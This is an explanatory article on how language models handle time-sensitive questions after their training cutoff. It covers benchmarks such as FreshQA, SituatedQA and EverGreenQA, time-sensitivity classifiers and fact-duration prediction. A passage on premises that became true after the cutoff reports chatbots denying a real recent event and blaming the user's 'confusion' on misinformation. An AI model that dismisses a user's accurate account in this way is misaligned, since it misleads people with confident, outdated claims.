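# Recognizing time-sensitive questions and stating knowledge as of a date

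## What makes a question time-sensitive?

A time-sensitive question, such as "Who is the pope?", is one whose correct answer depends on when someone asks it. An evergreen question, such as "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", is one whose answer nobody expects to change. The difference matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because their training text stops at some date and people use them for months or years afterwards.

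In late May 2025, Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was. The question was part of the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters tested four AI assistants. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died on 21 April and been succeeded by Leo XIV. The BBC had already tested the model, GPT-4o, in December 2024, so its answer was correct when its training data ended but out of date by the time Yle asked. Newer systems make the same mistake. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. On 15 September, DeepSeek replied that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news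 report on the test.

### Three dates and the gap

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights, the numbers set during training, without documents or a search engine. The model's cutoff is the date its training data ends, though the date a developer states can differ from the date found by testing.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, separated three dates that bear on an answer:

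- the evidence date, when someone wrote the documents that the system consults;
- the training date, which they take from the latest document in the training data;
- the query date, when the user asks.

The correct answer to a time-sensitive question is the one that is true on the date of the query. In 2006, the answer to "Where are the next Summer Olympics?" was Beijing, and by 2009 it was London. The gap between a model's cutoff and the query date grows for as long as the model is in use. If a model's data ends in January 2026 and someone asks it a question that October, the gap is nine months.

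The evidence date needs to be considered separately because a system that searches the web can still rely on outdated sources. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. ChatGPT also had web sources for its answer about the pope, including Wikipedia's article on Yle.

A gap does not by itself make an answer wrong. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give the condition exactly. They treat a fact as a function of time, constant over each stretch in which one answer holds. If *a*(*t*) is the correct answer on date *t*, the fact has drifted for a given model when

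*a*(cutoff) ≠ *a*(now).

One of their examples is Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff. The correct answer was Josh Shapiro. The condition compares only the answer at the cutoff with the answer at the time of the question, so an answer can change and change back without counting as drift. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) mention such a case in *FreshLLMs*. The series *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could have been right by luck.

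A model's training cutoff limits how recent an answer from its weights can be, but many answers were already outdated at the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and counted an answer as current if it was right at the model's own cutoff. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a related failure in open-weight models, where the default response favors the older fact even though the newer one can be recovered from the model.

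### How a question depends on time

Some questions are clearly time-sensitive because they contain words like "latest", "current", "newest" or "last". These are the easiest to spot, but chatbots still get them wrong. In September 2026, Tom's Guide asked three chatbots to name Apple's newest iPhone for its article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 Pro models and the foldable iPhone Duo, while Claude named the iPhone 17 series, even with search switched on. Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy. Several chatbots answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.

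More often, a question depends on the date without containing any word about time. "Who is the mayor of Atlanta?" is about the current mayor because it is in the present tense. Full Fact's question about how much money asylum seekers receive to live on is another example. Several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, and the error matters to anyone who depends on the payment. Questions in the past tense can also be time-sensitive. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) shows that the answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014.

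The time-dependent part may also be a single noun in a request about something else. *Pope Leo jokes AI still thinks Francis is pope* (Guzik, 2026) reports an example from an unnamed source close to the Spanish bishops' conference. In June 2026, Pope Leo told Spain's bishops that he had asked an AI system what the pope should say to them, and that its reply began "Pope Francis would say". Any good answer depended on who the pope was, even though the request didn't ask that.

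A question can also rest on a premise that is no longer true. Vu and colleagues give the example "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" Musk had been married before but had no spouse when they wrote, so the right response was to correct the premise. If he marries again, the question will have an ordinary answer. A model whose cutoff falls before a premise becomes false has the same outdated information as the user, and so has no basis for correcting it.

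Conversely, a premise may have become true only after the cutoff. In January 2026, after the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about it. Both denied that it had happened, and ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relays the exchange in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* and adds that Claude and Google's system got the news right. In Rzeczpospolita's *AI skasowała Leona XIV. Historia absurdalnej pomyłki sztucznej inteligencji*, a columnist recounts that more than a year into Leo's papacy, Gemini 3.5 Flash described his election to her as a detailed fictional scenario circulating online. A model relying only on its weights may be unable to distinguish a premise that was never true from one that came true last week, since both conflict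 with what it learned. Training a model to rebut false premises may therefore also lead it to reject accurate reports of recent events.

A question anchored to a past date keeps the same answer whenever someone asks it. For example, the answer to "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" will always be Spain. In their 2021 work, Zhang and Choi made unstable questions stable by appending a phrase such as "as of 2017", which gives "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" They estimated that about 10% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, already contain a phrase that fixes the context.

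A model may not know an answer even when that answer is stable. The World Cup question is evergreen now, but a model with a cutoff before July 2026 needs a search to answer it. A model can also be wrong about an anchored fact from well before its cutoff. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it named Toshiba instead of Sharp. A warning about events since the cutoff would not have helped, because this was an ordinary error about an earlier fact.

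### How fast, and how predictably, answers change

Time-sensitive questions differ greatly in how fast their answers tend to change. Vu and colleagues built a test set called FreshQA around this difference. Its 600 questions, written by researchers and freelancers, fall into four categories.

| Category | Definition | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | The answer almost never changes | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
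| Slow-changing | The answer typically changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing | The answer typically changes within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? | *Dorfromantik* |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play |

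Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week, so their "fast-changing" category does not cover share prices or the weather. The false-premise category does not indicate how fast an answer might change. Djokovic's absence in 2022 is permanent, but if Musk married, the question about his spouse would move into the fast-changing group. The labels also describe only the change expected after the day someone assigns them. One never-changing question is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. It did in 2023, and no further change is likely. But for a model whose data ended in 2022, "no" was correct at the cutoff and wrong a year later.

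Vu and colleagues ran the test in April 2023, on models now long superseded, and found that larger models were not reliably better at questions whose answers change quickly. This is as one would expect, since extra parameters cannot store facts that the training text does not contain.

Changes differ in predictability as well as speed. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) compared some of the reference answers from six older question-answering benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring models, with the answers as of 2025. They sorted the outdated ones by the kind of change behind them.

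**Scheduled change.** One benchmark gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. Pletenev and colleagues updated this to Milan, but the Milan Games took place in February 2026, so that answer is also out of date and the next host is the French Alps. Another benchmark gives 18 as the number of teams in the Greek Super League, which had 14 in 2025. A model that has today's date can work out that a Winter Olympics has passed, even if it has no record of the event. For the football league, it can work out only when the number could change, which is at the start of a season.

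Some answers change occasionally, at no fixed time but at a fairly familiar rate, as when ministers leave office, footballers move clubs or people remarry. One reference answer lists Karin Stoltenberg's husband as working at the United Nations, but by 2025 he had died. A model can infer that such an answer is probably out of date without being able to identify when it stopped being true.

Some answers change at unpredictable times. The reference answer to "What is the largest economy in Africa?" is Nigeria, but in 2025 the answer was South Africa. The question seems to ask for a fact from a geography textbook. A model is most likely to state this kind of answer without qualification.

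Outdated reference answers also distort model scores, because a model that gives today's correct answer is marked wrong. Pletenev and colleagues put the share of time-sensitive ("mutable") questions at 18% in Natural Questions, 17% in MuSiQue and 6% in TriviaQA, with an average of about 10% across the six benchmarks. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 39.9% of the evergreen questions in Natural Questions from its weights, and 34.4% of the mutable ones. Some of that difference may come from outdated reference answers rather than outdated knowledge in the model.

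### SituatedQA: the same questions, three years later

SituatedQA measures how much a few years matter by updating the answers to old questions. Zhang and Choi took questions from four existing datasets, including real Google searches from Natural Questions, and asked annotators whether each answer depends on when the question is asked. For time-dependent questions from NQ-Open, crowdworkers then used Wikipedia as of February 2021 to write a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the start and end dates of each. Identifying time-dependent questions was hard even for people, because it takes knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. For example, an annotator has to know some of Kazakhstan's history to see that the answer to a question about its capital depends on the date.

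In their 2023 paper, Zhang and Choi used a test set of 322 of these questions, with answers from both 2018 and 2021. The answer had changed for 157 of them, or 49%. They scored two question-answering systems, both trained on the 2018 answers, against each set of answers. One system's share of exactly correct answers fell from 36.0% on the 2018 set to 17.4% on the 2021 set, and the other's fell from 37.9% to 17.1%.

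The 49% comes from a set of questions that Zhang and Choi chose for their time dependence, so it does not describe questions in general. They found that roughly 16.5% of all NQ-Open questions depend on context, which includes place as well as time. The share depends heavily on who is asking and what they use the system for. Most of the questions that Pletenev and colleagues drew from the queries of an AI assistant's users were mutable.

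All 322 questions could have had new answers by 2021, but 165 of the answers had not changed, so a model that treated every answer as out of date would have been wrong about half the time. Recognizing that an answer can change is therefore a separate judgment from estimating how likely it is to have changed. Recognition requires only the question and some knowledge of the world. The estimate also requires the length of the gap and some idea of the fact's duration, which is how long a particular answer stays true. Deciding what to say is a third judgment, which depends on what the reader will do with the answer and whether the model can look it up. Suppose that, nine months after the cutoff, someone asks how many teams play in the Greek Super League. A model may recognize that the number can change and estimate that it probably has not, but it must still choose between stating the number plainly,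 adding a date, and searching.

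## Can models recognize that an answer may have changed?

The better language models of 2024 and 2025 could tell most time-sensitive questions from evergreen ones when prompted. The main evidence is EverGreenQA, a dataset that Pletenev and colleagues released in 2025 and used to test 12 models, along with a small classifier of their own. Their test covers only labeling on request, so a good score does not show that a model uses the distinction when it answers. A chatbot that names a former prime minister as the current one might still label the question as time-sensitive if asked.

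### Building EverGreenQA

The dataset starts from factual questions that people put to an AI chat assistant during internal testing. Trained linguists labeled each question as evergreen or mutable, then looked up and wrote the correct answer. Because most of these questions were mutable, Pletenev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,449 more questions with answers, which the linguists checked. The paper describes these additions as evergreen in one place and as a mix of both kinds in another, so the balance of the training data is uncertain. The full set has 4,757 questions, 3,487 for training and 1,270 for testing.

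GPT-4.1 also translated the questions from Russian into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. People fluent in the target languages checked a sample of 100 test questions. They found no errors in English, Hebrew, German or Arabic, and two minor ones in Chinese.

The linguists generally treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, and used common sense about the subject in unclear cases. They labeled a question about the largest lakes on Earth as evergreen, since nobody expects to discover a bigger one. A question about the largest known star counts as mutable because astronomers have revised that record recently. Questions about Mike Tyson's age and the country with the longest railway are also mutable.

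### How EG-E5 works and how it scores

The classifier, EG-E5, uses E5-Large, a multilingual encoder that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Training adjusts the encoder so that a question's numbers predict the linguists' label. One classifier handles all seven languages. Its only input is the question, without an answer or today's date.

Pletenev and colleagues used translated FreshQA questions for validation, which guides choices made during training, and merged the slow-changing and fast-changing categories into one mutable class. Of the four encoders they compared, E5-Large did best, scoring 0.848 on FreshQA and 0.906 on the EverGreenQA test questions. The FreshQA score is the better guide to how the classifier would do on questions from another source, but it may be too high because they also used FreshQA to help select the model.

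The 0.906 is a weighted F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of the questions given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the questions deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weighted F1 score averages the F1 scores of the two labels, weighting each by its share of the test questions. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 76 of 100 questions are mutable and a model calls all 100 mutable. Its F1 is 0.86 for the mutable questions and 0 for the evergreen ones, so its weighted score is 0.66 even though it did not distinguish between the two kinds of question.

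One label probably covers about 76% of the test questions. Pletenev and colleagues report a score of 0.637 for a random baseline, and guessing each label as often as it occurs would produce that score with such a split. Scores in the 0.6s and low 0.7s are therefore weak.

| System | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
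| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.806 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.728 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random baseline | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium, 4k version | 0.503 |
| Phi-3 medium, 128k version | 0.366 |

Numbers followed by B are model sizes in billions of parameters. Larger models mostly did better, though the 32B version of Qwen beat the 72B one. Both versions of Phi-3 fell below the baseline, perhaps because they favored the rarer label or because their replies did not follow the requested format. Most of the other models did about as well in Arabic or Chinese as in English.

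EG-E5's lead over Llama 3.1 70B is about 40 of the 1,270 questions, and some of it may reflect a difference in definitions. The prompt described mutable answers as typically changing within "several years or less", while the linguists used a horizon of decades. A question whose answer changes every 15 years could therefore be evergreen under the prompt and mutable for the linguists. EG-E5 learned the linguists' distinction from thousands of examples, while the language models had only ten. The comparison shows that a small trained classifier can do this job with little compute, but not how well a large model would do with the linguists' own instructions.

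### Where the classifier goes wrong

EG-E5 mistook evergreen questions for mutable ones twice as many times as it did the reverse. Those mistakes would lead to needless warnings or searches. Mistaking a mutable question for an evergreen one is more dangerous, because a system that trusts the label would state an outdated answer as settled.

The classifier made errors in both directions on questions with superlatives. It labeled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" as mutable. The two questions have the same grammar, so telling them apart requires knowledge that popularity shifts and that the history of money mostly does not. The classifier also failed to account for the fact that the list of Stephen King's works can still grow. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about a person become evergreen once that person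 has died, but applying this rule requires information about who is alive.

Recent dates also caused errors. EG-E5 classified "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" as mutable, although the answer is fixed. A system without access to the current date can't determine whether 2024 is over. Supplying the date may not be enough for a language model, because it does not store the current year as a single value. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* describes measuring that year by asking the model directly and by inferring it from the verb tense the model associates with different dates. Further training on text with shifted years easily changed the stated year, but it moved the year implied by tense to the target in only one of eight models.

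### Uncertainty as a signal

A model's uncertainty might also be a sign that an answer is unstable, even when the model isn't asked whether it is. If the training text named several successive holders of an office, the model could spread its probability over several names. Pletenev and colleagues tested this idea on 400 questions, half evergreen and half mutable, using two standard measures of uncertainty. Both work on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

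Perplexity is low when the model assigned a high probability to each token it produced. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Mean token entropy also accounts for the alternatives to each token in the answer. It computes −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*) at each position, over every token *w* that could come next, and averages the results over the answer. It is high when the model spread probability across many possible next tokens.

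Both measures correlated weakly with the linguists' labels in all 11 models tested, with coefficients from 0.17 to 0.35. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the labels. In a separate analysis, Pletenev and colleagues found that each measure had little power to predict the label.

They also report slightly stronger signals in larger models. Their own figures do not support this:

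| Family | Smaller model: perplexity, entropy | Larger model: perplexity, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.33, 0.33 | 70B: 0.20, 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.23, 0.27 | 27B: 0.26, 0.29 |
| Mistral | 7B: 0.33, 0.35 | 24B: 0.34, 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 0.25, 0.25 | 72B: 0.29, 0.31 |

The correlation drops clearly with size for Llama. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since a correlation measured on 400 questions has a standard error of about 0.05. Pletenev and colleagues conclude in the appendix to the same paper that size has no clear relationship with how well uncertainty predicts the label.

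Elbadry and colleagues found even less signal, but they tested whether uncertainty reveals that a particular answer has changed since the model's cutoff, rather than whether a question is time-sensitive. All their questions are time-sensitive because they concern positions that change hands, such as head of government, football coach or company owner. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Token entropy averaged 0.53. Uncertainty may therefore help a little in separating changeable questions from stable ones, but it gives almost no indication of which changeable answers are out of date.

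A linear probe did much better, scoring 0.83 to 0.95 depending on the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model can't have stored a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must be using something else. When Elbadry and colleagues amplified a direction in the activations that separates outdated answers from correct ones, probability shifted among different holders of the same office. They concluded that this direction reflects competition between names rather than whether an answer is outdated.

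### Does the label help predict whether an answer is right?

Recognizing that a question's answer can change might help a model judge whether its own answer is reliable. Pletenev and colleagues call this ability to judge its own answers self-knowledge, and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether the model's answer was right, using one of five measures of its uncertainty. They then trained classifiers that also used EG-E5's estimated probability that the question is evergreen, and others that used only that probability.

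They report that the best result used the evergreen score in 16 of 18 comparisons (three metrics on six benchmarks). The AUROC figures, which here measure the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, are less impressive.

| Benchmark | Best with uncertainty alone | Best with uncertainty and evergreen score | Evergreen score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
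| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The evergreen score alone separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding it to an uncertainty measure raised AUROC in 17 of the 30 pairings of measure and benchmark, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 6. AUROC rose most on SQuAD and did not rise on Natural Questions with any of the five measures. With only 500 questions per benchmark, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be noise.

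Six of the 16 reported wins are on AUPRC, which takes a ranking of answers from most to least likely to be right and averages the precision over every possible cutoff. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of answers that are right. On TriviaQA, Llama answered about 66% of the questions correctly, and the evergreen score alone got an AUPRC of 0.65, about the same as a random ranking. It still came first because every uncertainty measure scored lower, including one with an AUROC of 0.72 and an AUPRC of 0.51. A ranking with an AUROC of 0.72 would normally have an AUPRC above the random level.

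The same reversal appears on SQuAD, where the uncertainty measure with the best AUROC has the worst AUPRC. This may be because the calculation ranked the answers in the wrong order, in which case an uninformative score would have the highest AUPRC. Natural Questions fits this explanation less well, because the evergreen score's AUPRC there was 0.72, far above the roughly 39% of answers that were right, even though its AUROC was exactly 0.50.

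Three of the ten other wins are ties and seven are improvements of 0.03 or less, so the evidence for a benefit to self-knowledge is weak.

These benchmarks were unlikely to show a large benefit because few of their questions are mutable (0.1% in 2WikiMultihopQA). Most of Llama's errors there concern stable facts that it never learned or could not combine, and an evergreen label doesn't help detect those errors. A fairer test would use questions that people ask an assistant, where mutable questions are common and outdated knowledge causes more of the errors.

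### MULAN and UAR

Two projects from 2024 tried to detect time-sensitivity from a model's internals. The models they used are long out of date, but their methods are still instructive because each used a shortcut to get its training labels.

In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) asked whether models represent mutable facts differently from immutable ones. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Germany, capital, Berlin). Their benchmark, MULAN, has 35 relations and about 47,000 queries. Thirteen relations are mutable, such as the team a footballer plays for. Of the 22 immutable relations, 12 have a single answer and 10 have several at once, such as the countries that border France.

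The relations with several answers serve as a control, because lower confidence on mutable facts might only reflect the number of possible answers. Shuffled training text pairs Gianluigi Buffon with both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain as the team he plays for, just as it pairs France with both Germany and Spain as countries it borders.

Models were less confident about mutable facts even when compared with this control. Fierro and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token, in six models with about 7 billion parameters each. For the base version of Llama 2, average confidence was 0.55 on immutable facts with one answer, 0.41 on immutable facts with several answers and 0.28 on mutable facts. The chat version was much more confident in all three categories, at 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. Training a model to act as an assistant may therefore make much of the difference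 hard to detect from answer probabilities alone.

Fierro and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell mutable facts from immutable ones. They trained the probes on some relations and tested them on others, so memorizing that "capital" is immutable would not have helped. Accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 across models, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the sentence templates. They also checked whether the probes were only detecting how well known each subject is, and found that this could not explain the results.

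A probe with enough freedom can find a pattern in almost anything, so they also measured how hard the pattern was to learn. They imagined sending the labels in batches, with a probe trained on earlier batches predicting the next. If the first batch has *t*₀ labels of *K* possible kinds, the total message length in bits is

*L* = *t*₀ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label),

where the sum runs over all later labels and *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct one. Good predictions make the message short. In one comparison for Llama 2, the real labels took 537 bits and labels assigned to relations at random took 4,722. The distinction between mutable and immutable was therefore easy to read from the model's representations.

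*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes UAR, a system that decides whether a model should look something up before it answers. UAR consists of four small classifiers that read the internal state of an unmodified Llama 2 model. One of them detects whether a question is time-sensitive. Cheng and colleagues trained this classifier on time-sensitive examples from the TAQA dataset and static trivia questions from TriviaQA.

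This classifier was right 99.4% of the time on new questions from the same two datasets. Such high accuracy is suspect because every time-sensitive example came from one dataset and every static example from the other, so a classifier can get them right by recognizing each dataset's style. Some of the static labels are also wrong, since TriviaQA includes questions such as "Who is fifth in line to the throne?"

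The complete UAR system triggered a search for more than 99% of TAQA's questions. On FreshQA questions whose answers change, it did so for 78.5% with the smaller Llama model and 73.3% with the larger. Any of several criteria can trigger a search, so the time classifier alone may have flagged fewer questions.

Both approaches did badly on EverGreenQA. A classifier trained on MULAN's data scored between 0.22 and 0.44 depending on the language, well below what guessing would score. UAR's scores ranged from 0.50 in English, the language of its training questions, to 0.71 in Arabic and Chinese, so its higher scores may come from defaulting to the more common label.

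MULAN assigns labels to relations rather than to individual questions. It labels every "sister city" fact immutable, for example, although towns can start and end such partnerships. Its facts are also short statements that include the answer, which look little like the open-ended questions people ask an assistant. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the poor results of both methods to unrealistic assumptions of this kind.

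Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, show that the source of the labels can reverse a finding about whether changing or static facts are easier to update. They compared MULAN with DynamicQA, a dataset that treats a fact as changing if Wikipedia editors have often revised it. DynamicQA labels some stable facts as changing, such as who directed a film, because editors also make revisions to clear up ambiguities. To measure how easily facts can be updated, Dey and colleagues tested how far a contradicting passage shifts a model's answers. With DynamicQA's labels, the chat version of Llama 2 shifted slightly less on changing facts than on static ones (6.6 against 6.9). With MULAN's labels, the same model shifted more on changing facts (7.1 against 6.0).

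### What a yes/no label hides

EverGreenQA has careful labels on realistic questions, but a yes/no label omits most of the information a model needs, including how quickly an answer may change. Questions about today's exchange rate and the length of the Amazon both count as mutable, although the first answer will be wrong tomorrow and the second may stay correct for decades. FreshQA keeps some of this information by separating fast-changing from slow-changing answers, but EG-E5's training removes it by merging the two categories.

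The line between mutable and evergreen questions is also partly arbitrary. EverGreenQA labels "What year was the last solar eclipse?" mutable and "In what year was the last eruption of Mount Vesuvius?" evergreen, though both are about the latest event in a series that will continue. They differ in how long the answer is likely to stay correct, and Vesuvius has not erupted since 1944.

Other cases depend on what counts as a change. The dataset labels the length of the Amazon mutable and the area of Liechtenstein evergreen, though a new measurement could change either figure. It also labels the number of elephant species evergreen, but that answer can change if zoologists reclassify the animals. A model that warns about outdated information may need to distinguish a change in the world from a revision of what people know about it.

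Two careful annotators could disagree about such cases. Pletenev and colleagues had a team leader review the labeling, but they don't report how often the linguists agreed. Without that figure, it is unclear how much EG-E5 could improve on its score of 0.906. If people would disagree on one question in twelve, it is already close to the limit.

The most developed alternative replaces the two labels with twelve. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions by the expected time until the answer changes, from within an hour to never. They had Llama 3.3 70B label each question 13 times and took its most frequent choice. They also marked whether each question's rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them, so no single label fits a question about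 who is leading.

Six graduate students labeled a sample of 240 questions, each with a short description of the circumstances. Their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighboring class also counts. Most mismatches were therefore by two or more classes, which suggests that the people and the model disagreed about more than the boundaries between classes. In the dataset, disagreement among Llama's 13 answers also counts as evidence that the rate of change varies with circumstances, but some of that disagreement may only mean that the model was unsure.

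The finer task proved much harder than a yes/no choice. Piryani and colleagues tested six open models, and the best, Gemma 3 27B with a few examples in the prompt, classified 52% of the questions correctly. When neighboring classes also counted as correct, Qwen 2.5 72B did best, with 81%. In a further test, Gemma had to label the same question in two situations that called for different labels, as with the medal table during and between the Games. It got 47% right in the first situation and 45% in the second, but got both right for only 15% of the questions. This matters because an assistant should treat a question about a minister differently during a government crisis.

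These scores measure agreement with Llama 3.3's labels, and the models tested are not current. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only judged whether a question's rate of change varies. There appears to be no published test, with two labels or twelve, of the frontier models in use in October 2026. These models may well do better than those in the studies, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

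Recognizing that an answer may change can also take specialist knowledge. EG-E5 wrongly classed as evergreen a question about how a family can use maternity capital, a Russian state benefit, to build a house. The answer depends on rules that the government can amend, although the question reads like a request for instructions. A model needs some knowledge of the benefit to recognize this, and more to judge how soon the rules might change. Linguists labeled EverGreenQA, and graduate students checked the twelve-class dataset. Neither group could be expected to know which drug guidelines or tax rules are under review, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle questions in medicine and law, where acting on an outdated answer can do serious harm.

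## How likely is it that a given answer is out of date?

The chance that an answer is out of date depends mainly on how long ago the model's cutoff was and how long answers of that kind usually last. Anyone who knows the cutoff and today's date can calculate the first, but the second has to be predicted. In 2023, Zhang and Choi trained small models to predict it and used the predictions to lower a question-answering system's confidence in facts that had probably changed. This brought confidence much closer to accuracy on a set of time-dependent questions, but did little to show which particular answers were wrong.

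### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Zhang and Choi call the task fact duration prediction. Given a fact, the system has to predict how long it stays true. For "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", the correct duration is four years. The system works in four steps:

1. A conversion model rewrites a question and its answer as a statement. "Who are the judges on Asia Got Talent?", with the answer Vanness Wu, becomes "Vanness Wu is the judge on Asia Got Talent".
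2. The system adds a comma, the word "lasting" and two blanks, because a duration needs at least a number and a unit.
3. BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks, reads the sentence and produces a list of numbers for each blank. The system averages the two lists.
4. A small neural network turns the average into a prediction.

The last step comes in two versions. The classification version gives a probability for each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. The regression version gives a single number, the logarithm of the duration in seconds. A logarithmic scale measures errors as ratios, so mistaking one month for two counts as much as mistaking ten years for twenty.

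Training required many facts with known durations, which Zhang and Choi derived from two existing datasets. TimeQA covers 70 kinds of relation from Wikidata, such as where a person lives. An answer's duration is the time from its start to the start of the next answer. For example, the businessman Patrick Burns lived in Oshawa, Ontario, from 1856 to 1878, so the duration of that answer is 22 years. TimePre consists of sentences from CNN and the Daily Mail that mention a duration, such as a report that a Crystal Palace goalkeeper had signed a new 12-month contract.

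For the test, they used the timelines in SituatedQA and measured how long each question's previous answer had lasted.

| System | Training data | Mean error in years | Mean squared error in log-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | None | 10.61 | 5.42 |
| Classification | TimeQA | 8.45 | 4.20 |
| Classification | TimePre | 8.77 | 40.51 |
| Classification | Both | 8.37 | 6.28 |
| Regression | TimeQA | 8.40 | 3.75 |
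| Regression | TimePre | 8.99 | 38.48 |
| Regression | Both | 8.15 | 3.58 |
| Always pick the closest of the 13 classes | None | 4.18 | 0.28 |

An error of about 8 years is large when many of these facts change within 10 years, but a minority of very large errors accounts for most of it. Zhang and Choi report that their models predicted 65% of the durations to within three years, compared with 11% for guessing the average. For the mean error to be about 8 years, the other 35% must have been off by roughly 18 years or more on average. Some error is also unavoidable with only 13 classes, since even a classifier that always picked the closest one would be off by 4.18 years.

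Measuring error in years also understates mistakes about short durations. Predicting an hour for something that lasts a year is an error of only one year, but a system that did this would treat nearly every answer as out of date. The classifier trained only on news has nearly the same error in years as the one trained on TimeQA (8.77 against 8.45), but its squared error in log-seconds is almost ten times as large. If the logarithms are natural, its predictions were typically off by a factor of several hundred, compared with about eight for the TimeQA version.

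A model trained on news text learns how long events take, but predicting how long a fact about a particular person or thing will last is a different skill. Zhang and Choi give the example of which team LeBron James plays for. To estimate how long the answer will last, a model has to know that he is a basketball player and that players tend to change teams every few years. With common sense alone, it could tell seconds from years but not one year from two. Zhang and Choi also tried larger versions of BERT and of a newer model, DeBERTa, but the results didn't improve substantially.

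### From a duration to a confidence

An answer from a model's weights is right today if it was right at the cutoff and has not changed since. Its probability of being right is therefore a product:

P(right now) = P(right at the cutoff) × P(still true now, given that it was right at the cutoff).

The system's original confidence, *c*, estimates the first factor. For the second, Zhang and Choi add up the predicted probabilities of all durations at least as long as the gap, *m*:

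adjusted confidence = *c* × Σ P(*d*), summed over all durations *d* ≥ *m*.

They call this sum a cumulative distribution function (CDF), but it is a survival function, *S*(*m*). A CDF gives the probability that a duration is at most some length, whereas this sum gives the probability that it is at least that long. The formula is right, but a programmer who implemented a CDF instead would give the most volatile facts the highest confidence.

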